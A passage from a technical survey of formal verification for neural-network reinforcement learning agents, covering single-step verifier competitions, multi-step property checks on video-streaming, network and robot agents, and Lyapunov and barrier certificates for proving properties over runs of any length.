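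Reachability tools and whiRL 2.0 both need a model, but whiRL 2.0's is very permissive and lets the link respond in almost any way. In principle, someone could give a reachability tool an equally permissive model. For Aurora this would achieve nothing, because every state is an initial state. The two Aurora properties are also liveness properties, which require that a good event eventually happens, and finding a set that no run can leave does not prove this.

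The permissive model limits what whiRL 2.0 can prove, because a property has to hold even under responses that no real link would produce. A tool that uses equations for the environment can prove properties that depend on how the environment behaves, for example that a car reaches the top of a hill.

A narrower version of the 2021 claim holds. It concerns the network of a learned controller for computer systems, without a supervisor and without equations for the controller's environment. Before whiRL 2.0, none of these tools had proved that such a network satisfies a property spanning several decisions in runs of any length. Of whiRL 2.0's own results, only the two Aurora proofs fit that description, and other published results contradict both.

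## Why proofs are harder to get than counterexamples

Proving a property usually takes more work than refuting one, even for single decisions, as an annual contest for network verifiers illustrates. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties in the main track and found counterexamples to 1,182. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, adjusts an input step by step towards a violation and, if that fails, calculates rough bounds on the output. It found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 per cent as many proofs. More than half of the counterexamples came from one set of queries about classifying sentences. Without that set, the figures are 66 and 24 per cent.

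Proofs are also harder to check. The organisers can test a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no equally simple test for an UNSAT answer. When two tools disagree, the organisers accept the counterexample if it is valid, so a false UNSAT answer can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. On 200 queries about small vision transformers, for example, the tool ACT reported 200 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 123. The researchers who proposed these queries had removed most cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound verifiers. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to output UNSAT proofs that others can check.

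### Network size and type

The agents that researchers verified in 2021 had tens to hundreds of neurons. Amir and colleagues wrote that year that no tool could verify industrial networks with millions of parameters. In the 2026 contest, the networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million:

| Networks | Parameters | Queries | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (turn advice for aircraft) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
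| NN4Sys (databases and video streaming) | 33,000 to 37 million | 194 | 194 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

Progress is easiest to see in the ACAS Xu queries, because researchers have used them since 2017. At first the queries took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools answered all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per query. The NN4Sys set is the closest to deep reinforcement learning agents, since it includes five networks that choose video bitrates.

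Much of the progress comes from a better way to calculate ranges. α,β-CROWN uses linear formulas as upper and lower limits on each neuron's output, instead of separate ranges that ignore the links between neurons. For example, if a ReLU neuron receives a sum z between −1 and 3, its output is at most ¾(z + 1) and at least z. The tool carries these limits through the network to the output. If they are too loose to settle the query, it splits the problem in two, for example by assuming that a neuron is on in one part and off in the other, and calculates again. Graphics processors can handle many of these parts at once.

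Verifiers have also become easier to write. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It came second in the contest, with 3,108 correct answers compared with the winner's 3,164.

However, the number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The VGG16 queries involve changes to the pixels of individual images, so the input stays close to a known point and the verifier can fix the states of many neurons in advance. A much smaller agent can be harder to verify if its inputs may take any value in their normal ranges. In recent results on Pensieve, described below, many queries remained unanswered for a network with about 100,000 parameters.

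Proofs are also harder to get for some types of network. Manganaris and colleagues note that many tools still accept only shallow or moderately deep feedforward networks with piecewise-linear activations. Agents with memory are particularly difficult because a recurrent network carries a hidden state from one decision to the next, so its action depends on everything it has observed. To prove that it never acts badly on a given observation, a verifier has to consider every hidden state that some real history could produce. Marzari and colleagues explain that there is no practical way to tell these states from impossible ones. Over-approximations include both, which leads to spurious counterexamples.

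One earlier method for verifying recurrent agents divides their hidden states into a finite number of groups, but that number grows exponentially with the size of the hidden state. Another computes reachable states from a complete, deterministic model of the environment. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that such methods cannot effectively verify recurrent agents. Transformers, which process a history of varying length, raise a similar difficulty, and their attention layers are not piecewise linear.

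Nearly all of the contest's queries concern a single evaluation of a network, while verifying an agent over several steps requires another copy of the network for each further decision. Marzari and colleagues point out that researchers have no standard set of problems for multi-step verification, so nobody can measure progress on it the way the contest does for single evaluations. A new file format, VNN-LIB 2.0, may help because it lets a single query refer to several networks or several copies of one.

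### Writing down the environment

An engineer can load the agent's network from a file but has to write the transition relation by hand, and a proof may depend on a single fact in that relation.

Suppose, for illustration, that a video player fetches the lowest bitrate whenever its buffer holds less than 12 seconds of video. Each segment adds four seconds, and no download takes more than ten. If the model says nothing else about download times, the verifier can start with four seconds in the buffer, let the next download take ten, and report that playback stalls. But suppose the link is always fast enough to deliver a lowest-bitrate segment within four seconds. With this fact in the model, a buffer of at least four seconds never falls below four:

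- Below 12 seconds, the player adds four seconds of video and uses up at most four.
- From 12 seconds upwards, it uses up at most ten and adds four, which leaves at least six.

"The buffer holds at least four seconds" is therefore an inductive invariant, and playback never stalls. The proof depends on the added fact, so it no longer applies if the link ever becomes slower than assumed.

Marzari and colleagues observe that most methods need a known or closely approximated model of the environment, while real systems face disturbances and changing conditions. They consider it an open question whether a guarantee should cover the agent alone, the agent in one environment, or the agent in a set of environments.

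Another approach is to choose a system whose steps are easy to describe. Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, studied a small wheeled robot, the Turtlebot 3, that has to reach a target without a map. Its network receives nine numbers: seven distances measured by laser, the direction of the target and the distance to it. It chooses between moving forward, turning left and turning right. After a move forward, the new distances depend on obstacles that the robot may not have detected, so the researchers could not easily write down that step. Turning was simpler. They set the angle between neighbouring laser beams to 30 degrees, the same as the angle of each turn, so that a right turn moves the readings along by one place:

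(l₁, l₂, …, l₇) → (l₂, l₃, …, l₈)

Only l₈ is new, and this sliding window let the researchers verify series of turns without a map. They could not express the property they most wanted to verify, that the robot eventually reaches its target, so they checked instead that it does not turn on the spot forever.

An inaccurate model undermines a proof more than a counterexample. Engineers can replay a counterexample on the real system and discard it if the failure does not occur. Amir and colleagues confirmed on a physical robot that the agents they had rejected were flawed. But no single experiment can confirm the model behind a proof, because the proof relies on the model including every response the real system can give.

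### Agents that choose at random

Agents that choose actions at random, such as the original Pensieve, use the softmax function, which gives every action a probability above zero. The property "Pensieve never chooses the highest bitrate on a slow connection" is therefore strictly false for every random version of Pensieve, even one that would make this choice once in a billion years.

A useful property has to limit the probability of a bad action, so a single bad run no longer refutes it. The limit has to be very low if the agent runs for long. An agent with an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a bad action at each decision has a 63 per cent chance of at least one bad action in 1,000 decisions.

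Zangooei and colleagues note that agents for computer systems and networks usually run deterministically after training and take the action with the highest score, so the problem of random choice does not arise. If an agent does choose at random, a verifier can sometimes reason about the distribution of its actions instead. The original Aurora network outputs the mean of a normal distribution, from which the sender draws its action. In the version that Zangooei and colleagues studied, the standard deviation is 0.5. They count it as a violation if a small change in the inputs moves the mean from 0.25 or more to −0.25 or less. At exactly these values, the first action has a 69 per cent chance of being positive and the second has the same chance of being negative, so two independent draws have a 48 per cent chance of going from raising the rate to lowering it. Zangooei and colleagues give about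 40 per cent, but their formula yields 48. The verifier only has to compare two means, which is an ordinary query.

This does not work for policies that choose randomly among discrete actions, because softmax is not piecewise linear. Marzari and colleagues describe newer tools that calculate probabilities directly. PT-LiRPA, for example, bounds the probability of an unsafe action when the input is uncertain. Other methods cover whole runs, either by sampling them or by calculating probabilities step by step through a simplified model of the environment. Their guarantees hold with a stated confidence rather than with certainty. Manganaris and colleagues expect more researchers to accept weaker guarantees so they can verify larger networks and make fewer assumptions about the environment.

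### Properties for states with no agreed right action

Even with a good model and a fast solver, users need a property to check, and in most states nobody knows the best action. diffRL, the tool with which Zangooei and colleagues went beyond point properties, avoids this difficulty by comparing the agent's decisions on two related inputs, x and x + s. It works as follows:

1. Let x take any value in a chosen region, and limit the change s. To test robustness, let every input change by at most a small amount ε. To test whether the agent reacts in the right direction, let only the relevant inputs change, and only in one direction.
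2. List every pair of actions (i, j) that would break the property if the agent chose i for x and j for x + s.
3. For each pair, use two copies of the network to query whether output i can be the highest for x while output j is the highest for x + s.

If any query returns SAT, the property is false and the two inputs are a counterexample. If all return UNSAT, the property holds throughout the region. Splitting the property by pairs doesn't change the result, and it makes each query simpler. "Output 3 is the highest" is a short list of linear inequalities, whereas a query that doesn't specify which output is highest forces the solver to consider every possibility in both copies.

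One property checked for Pensieve was that a slightly higher measured download speed should not lower the bitrate by three or more levels. With six bitrates, six pairs are that far apart, such as the highest and the lowest, and each pair needs its own query. In general, m ordered actions and a minimum drop of d levels give (m − d)(m − d + 1)/2 pairs. CMARS, an agent that shares out radio capacity in a mobile network, required 28 queries per property with 15 actions and d = 8, and 105 with 30 actions and d = 16. Robustness required twice as many because the action may change in either direction.

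Zangooei and colleagues sent the queries to Marabou, α,β-CROWN and Gurobi, a general-purpose optimisation program, and stopped each query after ten minutes. Marabou could not handle the structure of their Pensieve network, so only the other two checked it. With ε set to 0.01, the main results were:

| Agent | Network | Safe, unsafe and unknown queries |
|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | 103,174 parameters | Most answered when each input could take 60 or 80 per cent of its range; many more unknown at 100 per cent |
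| Pensieve | 27,142 parameters | About 45 per cent fewer unknown than for the larger network |
| CMARS, 15 or 30 actions | Two hidden layers of 32 neurons | None unknown with Gurobi |
| CMARS, 15 actions | Three hidden layers of 32 neurons | More unsafe and more unknown than with two layers; Marabou found up to 30 per cent more violations than Gurobi |
| CMARS, 30 actions | Three hidden layers of 32 neurons | Mostly safe; none unknown with α,β-CROWN |
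| Aurora | 9 inputs, layers of 128 neurons | At 70 per cent of each range, all safe with every solver; at 100 per cent, all unsafe with Gurobi and unknown with the other two |

The smaller Pensieve network was easier to verify than the larger one and earned almost the same reward. No solver was best throughout. For about 60 per cent of the queries answered for the larger network, one of the two solvers found an answer within the time limit and the other did not, compared with about 35 per cent for the smaller network.

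The proofs cover less of the input space than the percentages for the ranges suggest. Each of Aurora's nine inputs could take 70 per cent of its range, but the combined region has only 0.7⁹, or 4 per cent, of the full region's volume. All three Aurora properties held in that 4 per cent, but each failed somewhere in the rest. The gap is larger for Pensieve, which has more inputs. A region in the middle of each range may contain most situations that occur in practice, but it leaves out the extreme ones.

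The tolerances also limit what the Pensieve proofs establish. If the agent never lowered its bitrate after a small rise in measured speed, it would never lower it after a large rise either, because a large rise is a series of small ones. This argument fails if the bitrate may drop two levels after each small rise, because it could then drop four levels after two small rises. To close the gaps in whiRL 2.0's proof about slow connections, a verifier would have to rule out even one-level drops, which means checking 15 pairs of bitrates instead of six.

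The refutations needed no such qualification about tolerance. In a lightly loaded network, changing CMARS's inputs by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised its allocation from 3 units to 29. *Towards Verifying Monotonicity and Robustness Properties for Domain-Specific DRL Algorithms* (Zangooei, Tahmasbi Arashloo and Boutaba, 2023) had already reported a jump of 16 units after a change of 0.0001 in a smaller version of CMARS. The queries in that paper took 0.87 seconds on average for two hidden layers of 32 neurons, but could take hours for wider layers.

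An agent that always chose the same action would pass all of these tests. Zangooei and colleagues therefore recommend them as safety checks for agents that already perform well.

### Using counterexamples to repair and choose agents

Developers can use a counterexample to repair an agent long before anyone has a proof. CMARS, for example, failed in unusual situations that seem to have been rare in its training data, so more training on similar cases might correct the failures. Knowing the whole region in which the agent fails helps with both retraining it and writing an override rule.

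Some tools calculate the regions of inputs where a network fails. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find all the failing inputs of a network for aircraft collision avoidance. RF-ProVe, a sampling method, found about 90 per cent of the region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06 per cent. An override rule based on this result would still miss about a tenth of the failures.

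Counterexamples can also help a user choose between agents that performed equally well in training. In the robot study, Amir and colleagues trained 780 agents, 260 each with DDQN, Reinforce and PPO, which are standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Every agent had reached its target in at least 96 per cent of training runs. To make verification faster, they used two hidden layers of 16 neurons instead of the 64 in an earlier design, and accuracy was similar.

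They checked six properties of each agent with Marabou, a total of 4,680 queries. Three concerned single decisions: the robot should not drive into an obstacle straight ahead, slightly to the left or slightly to the right when it could turn away instead. The other three concerned endless turning on the spot. The robot might alternate between left and right, which takes two decisions to check, or keep turning the same way. Twelve turns of 30 degrees make a full circle and return the robot to the same readings, so those queries used 12 copies of the network. The table gives the number of agents that violated each property, followed by the number for which it held:

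| Failure | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision straight ahead | 248 / 12 | 254 / 6 | 197 / 63 |
| Collision on the left | 259 / 1 | 255 / 5 | 196 / 64 |
| Collision on the right | 258 / 2 | 252 / 8 | 207 / 53 |
| Alternating turns | 260 / 0 | 145 / 115 | 214 / 45 |
| Endless left turns | 56 / 77 | 5 / 185 | 26 / 198 |
| Endless right turns | 56 / 61 | 120 / 97 | 30 / 198 |

Of the 780 agents, 778 violated at least one property, and 752 could collide with an obstacle. The two that passed were both trained with PPO. At that rate, a user would have to train about 130 PPO agents to expect one that passes.

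Queries about collisions usually took seconds, and those about alternating turns took minutes. The 12-step queries often took hours, and about 29 per cent had no answer after 12 hours. The researchers could still reject agents, because one counterexample to any property was enough.

Amir and colleagues also looked for collisions with gradient attacks, which are faster than a solver and adjust the input step by step to bring the network closer to a violation. These attacks found 1,421 violations, whereas the solver Marabou found 2,126. A user who relied on the attacks would have gotten a misleading ranking and accepted some agents that can collide.

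The surviving agents are known to be free of only the six failures that the researchers checked. For example, an agent might still alternate forever between two left turns and two right turns, which is not one of the three patterns in the table. The survivors also differed in caution. Amir and colleagues used binary search to find how far away an obstacle had to be before each agent would move forward, and one of the two needed twice the distance of the other. A more cautious agent takes longer routes and may fail to reach a target close to an obstacle.

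Training a rejected agent for longer can also introduce new faults. The 780 agents included versions of the same agent saved at different points in training, and Amir and colleagues counted the cases in which an agent satisfied a property about endless turning and later violated it. There were 21 with DDQN, 10 with Reinforce and one with PPO. Zangooei and colleagues also found that some queries that had been safe for Pensieve became unsafe after more training.

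## Certificates and other proofs for runs of any length since 2021

A certificate can prove a property of long runs without unrolling them. It is a function V that assigns a number to every state. If V decreases at every step and is higher in every bad state than in any starting state, no run can reach a bad state, however long it lasts. A verifier can check these conditions with queries about a single step.

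### The conditions on a certificate

Control engineers have used such functions for more than a century. A Lyapunov function works like a measure of energy that drains away until the system comes to rest, and it proves that runs settle at a target state. A barrier function proves that runs never enter a bad region. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, combined the two to prove that an agent reaches a goal and meets no bad state on the way:

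| Function | Conditions | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov function | V is 0 at the target and positive elsewhere, and falls at every step | Runs settle at the target |
| Barrier function | V is at most β in initial states and above β in bad states, and no step takes it from β or less to more than β | No run reaches a bad state |
| Combined certificate | V is at most β in initial states and at least α in bad states, where α > β. From any state outside the goal with V ≤ β, each step lowers V by at least ε > 0 | Every run reaches the goal and meets no bad state before it |

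The combined certificate also needs a lower limit on V. V starts at β or less and keeps falling until the run reaches the goal, so before then it can't rise to α, where the bad states begin. V can't fall by ε forever without passing its lower limit, so the run must reach the goal.

For example, suppose an agent halves a number x at every step. Runs start between −1 and 1, the goal is to bring x within 0.1 of zero, and any x at a distance of 2 or more from zero is bad. Take V(x) = |x|, with β = 1 and α = 2. Outside the goal, |x| is more than 0.1, so each step lowers V by more than 0.05. Since V starts at 1 or less, every run must reach the goal within 18 steps. This bound is loose, because even the slowest run needs only four.

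A barrier function describes an inductive invariant, because no run leaves the set of states with V ≤ β. Certificates can therefore succeed where k-induction fails. For example, V(x) = |x| with β = 1 is a barrier function for the drifting system on which k-induction failed for every k. It describes the interval from −1 to 1, the same invariant that was used to prove that system safe.

The proof covers only the region in which the verifier has checked the conditions, so a run must not be able to leave it. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to ensure this with a verifier that accepts only boxes, meaning separate limits on each variable. For every state x in the box, with next state x′, the verifier checks that at least one of these statements is true:

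- V(x) is at least ρ, a limit that the user chooses;
- x′ is still in the box, and V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x).

The states in the box with V below ρ then form a set that no run leaves. The number κ sets how fast V shrinks. With κ = 0.1, V falls to about 0.5 per cent of its starting value in 50 steps. If time is continuous, V has no next value, so the verifier instead checks V's rate of change along the system's motion.

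### Using counterexamples to find a proof

Finding V is the hard part, since no method can always find an inductive invariant. Researchers now usually train a second neural network to serve as V. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, calls the result a "neural proof": a rule that says which conditions imply the property, and a trained function that a solver has shown to meet them. The training usually follows a loop:

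1. Train V, and often the agent with it, on sampled states until the conditions hold at all of them.
2. Ask a verifier for any state where a condition fails.
3. If there is one, add it to the training data and go back to step 1.
4. If the verifier returns UNSAT for every condition, stop. V is a certificate.

Each counterexample in this loop refutes the current candidate for V and helps improve the next one. The property may still hold, because the agent can be safe even if this V rises somewhere. If the loop runs out of time, the property is neither proved nor refuted.

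Checking V is also hard in the worst case. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, proved that checking whether a ReLU network is a valid Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete. Given a state that breaks a condition, it is quick to confirm that it does, but no known method can quickly confirm in every case that no such state exists.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, report that training the agent and V together from random weights often fails. They instead train the agent to imitate a standard linear controller, then train V for that agent, and then train the two together. They also build V to be zero at the target and positive elsewhere for any weights, so only the decrease in V has to be verified.

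### Docking a spacecraft

Mandal and colleagues' study applied this method to the spacecraft that k-induction had failed to handle fully. Amir and Katz, two of the three people behind whiRL 2.0, took part. A small craft with thrusters has to dock with another in two dimensions. Its state consists of two position coordinates and two velocities, and linear equations predict the next state from the agent's thrust. The craft must also keep to a speed limit that tightens as it approaches:

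speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

in metres and seconds. Ten metres away the limit is about 0.22 metres per second.

Mandal and colleagues first trained agents of several sizes and simulated 4,000 runs with each. Docking was easy to learn, and every network with at least eight neurons per layer docked in 99 or 100 per cent of runs. Safety varied erratically with network size. Networks with two layers of 16 neurons kept to the speed limit in 30 per cent of runs, those with layers of 32 in 5 per cent, those with layers of 64 in 100 per cent, and those with layers of 200 in 92 per cent.

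Docking took at least 50 steps on average, which made unrolling impractical. Unrolling an agent with two layers of 20 neurons, the size used, over 50 steps would produce a network of 2,000 neurons. Induction was difficult because the craft often approaches in a spiral, and it is hard to find a simple quantity that improves steadily along such a path. In the companion study, k-induction had shown only that a redesigned agent must at some point move closer to its target.

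The companion study also reports a failed attempt to follow sets of states. Mandal and colleagues divided positions and velocities into cells and used Marabou to find which cells could lead to which others. If the resulting graph had no loops and no way out of the region, the craft would have to reach the dock. But the graph contained loops, and dividing the cells further only revealed longer ones. A loop of cells need not correspond to any real run, because the craft may enter a cell at one point while the loop's next step starts from a different point in that cell.

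The certificate was a network with two layers of 30 neurons. A query about one step needs one copy of the agent and two copies of the certificate, one for the state before the step and one for the state after. These copies have 160 neurons in total, regardless of the length of the run.

They trained both networks on two penalties. One applies to initial states where V is above β, and the other to steps on which V does not fall enough:

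initial states: ReLU(δ₁ + V(x) − β)
steps: ReLU(δ₂ + ε + V(x′) − V(x))

The margins δ₁ and δ₂ train the networks to meet slightly stricter conditions than the proof requires. The penalty for steps had ten times the weight of the other penalty because the condition on steps was much harder to satisfy. After each counterexample, the team added several nearby points to the training data so that the networks would improve in the whole neighbourhood.

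Training a certificate for the whole task in this way rarely worked until two changes were made. Before them, only one of five attempts produced a proof within 12 hours when starting positions were up to 1 metre from the target in each direction, and none did for larger starting areas.

The first was to stop training V where its value was already clear. A wrapper around the network sets V to −10 in the goal and to 1.2 in bad states, with β = 1. The condition on bad states then holds automatically, and the network only has to learn V for the remaining states. With this wrapper, all five attempts succeeded for starts within 2 metres, two of five succeeded for starts within 3 metres, and none succeeded for larger distances.

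The second was to divide the journey into stages. One agent and its certificate bring the craft to the dock from nearby. A second pair, trained for a larger area, only has to bring it to a state that the first certificate covers, and so on outwards. A simple program chooses the agent for the current stage. Since each stage ends after finitely many steps, so does the whole journey. One series of stages gave these results:

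| Largest starting distance in each direction | Stages | Fastest total time | Average total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1 | 1.0 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 5 m | 2 | 1.8 hours | 3.0 hours |
| 7 m | 3 | 2.5 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 9 m | 4 | 3.6 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 11 m | 5 | 5.7 hours | 7.7 hours |

All five attempts at each later stage succeeded. The totals include only the fastest attempt at each earlier stage, so they leave out the work spent on slower and failed attempts.

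Mandal and colleagues proved both docking and safety for starting positions up to 11 metres away in each direction. This result is much stronger than the k-induction proof, but it applies to a different controller, which the team built by training five agents to fit their certificates and joining them with a switch. Their proof also assumes that the equations are exact, with no disturbance or measurement error. Nobody proved that the agent from the original benchmark docks, and that benchmark starts the craft up to 150 metres away.

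The deadline implied by the certificate is of little practical use because the team required V to fall by only 10⁻⁷ per step. If V stayed above zero outside the goal, a craft starting at V = 1 could take up to 10 million steps under the certificate, although simulated craft usually docked in about 50. Such a small required decrease also leaves little room for rounding errors in the solver.

### Verification during training

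Trainify, which Jin and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains an agent designed to be easy to verify. It groups the environment's states into regions and gives the agent only the region as its input, so the agent acts the same way throughout each one. A finite set of regions is much easier to search exhaustively than a continuous space. If verification finds that the agent violates a required property, Trainify divides the regions more finely and retrains the agent, repeating this until the properties hold.

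Yang and colleagues object that each round of this process learns from a single counterexample that took a long time to find. Their program, Reintrainer, changes the reward according to how far the agent falls short of the property. It also estimates how strongly each input affects the agent's output at different values. It then penalizes a violation more if the agent would have to move further, in terms of the inputs that matter, to get back to states where the property holds. They compared Reintrainer with Trainify on the same six control tasks and report that Reintrainer's agents earned better rewards and satisfied their properties more reliably.

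Reinfier, the verifier inside Reintrainer, passes its queries to existing tools such as Marabou and Verisig. Users write their properties in a short script and can leave a number unspecified, such as the lowest output the agent may give. Reinfier then searches for the value at which the verification result changes, much as whiRL 2.0 does for its thresholds. For properties that span several decisions, the user sets a maximum number of steps, so the limits of bounded search apply.

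### Certificates for random environments

Wind, sensor noise and other random disturbances can make V rise on some steps even when the agent behaves well. A certificate for such a system therefore requires V to fall on average. Suppose the user wants to prove that the agent reaches its goal safely with probability at least p. The usual conditions are:

- V is never negative;
- V is at most 1 in every initial state;
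- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every bad state;
- outside the goal, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p), its expected value after the next step is lower by at least ε.

This works for the same reason that a gambler who starts with one coin, never borrows and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever holding 100 coins. Likewise, if V starts at 1 and falls on average, it has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. With p = 0.99, V is at least 100 in every bad state, so the agent avoids all bad states with probability at least 99 per cent over a run of any length.

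High probabilities make these functions hard to verify. For p = 99.9999 per cent, V has to rise from 1 in the initial states to a million in the bad ones. Many verifiers check V at a grid of points and use a limit on its steepness to bound it between them, so a very steep V requires a very fine grid. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024), Badings, Koops and colleagues trained the logarithm of V instead, which only has to rise from 0 to about 14. With this change, they consistently verified agents at probabilities as high as 99.9999 per cent.

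*Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extended the approach to systems that run in continuous time, including a pendulum that a neural controller has to balance upright. A supermartingale is a random quantity that does not rise on average. The proven property can also include staying in the goal region after reaching it.

These proofs require a description of both the system and the randomness, and a change in either may invalidate them. *VeRecycle* (2025) addresses how much of a guarantee still holds after such a change, so that engineers do not always have to start again.

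### How far unbounded proofs had come by 2026

Most tools still verify one decision at a time. A 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues lists 17 methods for verifying trained agents, of which only three reason about several steps. Two of these give probabilistic guarantees, and the third is the family of neural Lyapunov methods. Marzari and colleagues caution that certificates still leave a verification problem, because the network that serves as V must itself be verified.

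Tools that analyze an agent together with its environment still usually stop after a fixed time. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) notes that the tools in ARCH-COMP, an annual contest for such systems, rarely cover more than a few hundred steps. *Vancomycert* (2026), a study of automated drug delivery, attributes this limit to growing over-approximation. Even *Closing the Loop* (September 2026), which aims to make these methods scale, defines safety over a fixed number of steps.

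Combining a logical proof with checks of single decisions avoids this limit. VerSAILLE takes this approach and, according to *Vancomycert*, provides a guarantee over unlimited time for systems that prevent aircraft collisions. In May 2026, *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* described a similar proof for a system that moves continuously. The proof was written in Rocq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. To its authors' knowledge, it was the first result of this kind in any such program.

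Hyperlyve, from November 2026, shows how large a system the Lyapunov approach can handle. Yarbrough and colleagues use a ReLU network as V and divide the state space into regions where the on-off pattern of its neurons is fixed. V is linear within each region, which simplifies both conditions. To show that V is positive, the tool only needs to check the region's corners. To show that V falls, it multiplies V's constant slope in each direction by the system's speed in that direction and checks that the sum is negative. Multiple processors can check different regions in parallel.

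| System | State variables | Neural controller | Hyperlyve | Competing tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | Two layers of 6 neurons | 11 seconds | 318 to 703 seconds |
| Two-jointed robot arm | 4 | Four layers of 64 neurons | 53 minutes | None succeeded |
| Epidemic in 8 linked groups | 8 | None | 30 seconds | No answer within an hour |
| Epidemic in 10 linked groups | 10 | None | 77 seconds | No answer within an hour |

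The times are only roughly comparable, because the tools use different kinds of certificate and some certify a smaller region than others. Adding a neural controller makes the task harder, as the arm took over 40 times as long as the largest epidemic model despite having fewer than half as many variables. Hyperlyve cannot yet train a controller, so it verified existing ones, which is closer to what whiRL 2.0 tried to do than what the docking study did.

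All of these tools leave out a small area around the target when they check that V falls, because the fall shrinks towards zero there and rounding errors can outweigh it. Hyperlyve leaves out states within 10⁻⁶ of the target in every coordinate, and its competitors leave out areas about 100 to 10,000 times as wide. Ledesma Martin and Pauli point out that such a check can show that the system ends up near the target, but does not by itself prove that it settles exactly there, though the difference hardly matters for a robot arm.

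The assumption that the environment's equations are known matters much more. Both Hyperlyve and the method of Ledesma Martin and Pauli require these equations. A certificate can allow for disturbances if their size has a known limit. Li and colleagues' condition lets a disturbance raise V slightly as long as V otherwise shrinks. Suppose each step reduces V by at least 10 per cent and a disturbance then adds at most 0.05. If a run starts with V at 0.5 or less, V will always stay at or below 0.5, because the next value is at most 0.45 + 0.05. However, the run may not settle at the target.

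If the equations are too complicated, a tool can replace them with a second neural network. Ladner and colleagues included queries of this kind about a controller for a simplified quadrotor drone in the 2026 verification contest. A small ReLU network, trained to imitate the drone's physics, computes the next state. A proof that uses this network applies to the drone only if someone also bounds the difference between the network and the drone's physics, an objection Ivanov and colleagues had raised in 2018.

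The controllers in these proofs have at most a few hundred neurons. None of this work from 2026 proves a property over unlimited time for a large transformer-based agent, and Marzari and colleagues list transformers as an open problem. Manganaris and colleagues see a conflict in robotics, where the complexity that has made learned controllers useful also seems to limit how much confidence anyone can have in them.

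Certificates have not settled the open questions about Aurora either, because the certificate function V would have to decrease for every response that whiRL 2.0's permissive model of the Internet allows. To get a stronger result, an engineer would first have to justify a model that allows fewer responses.
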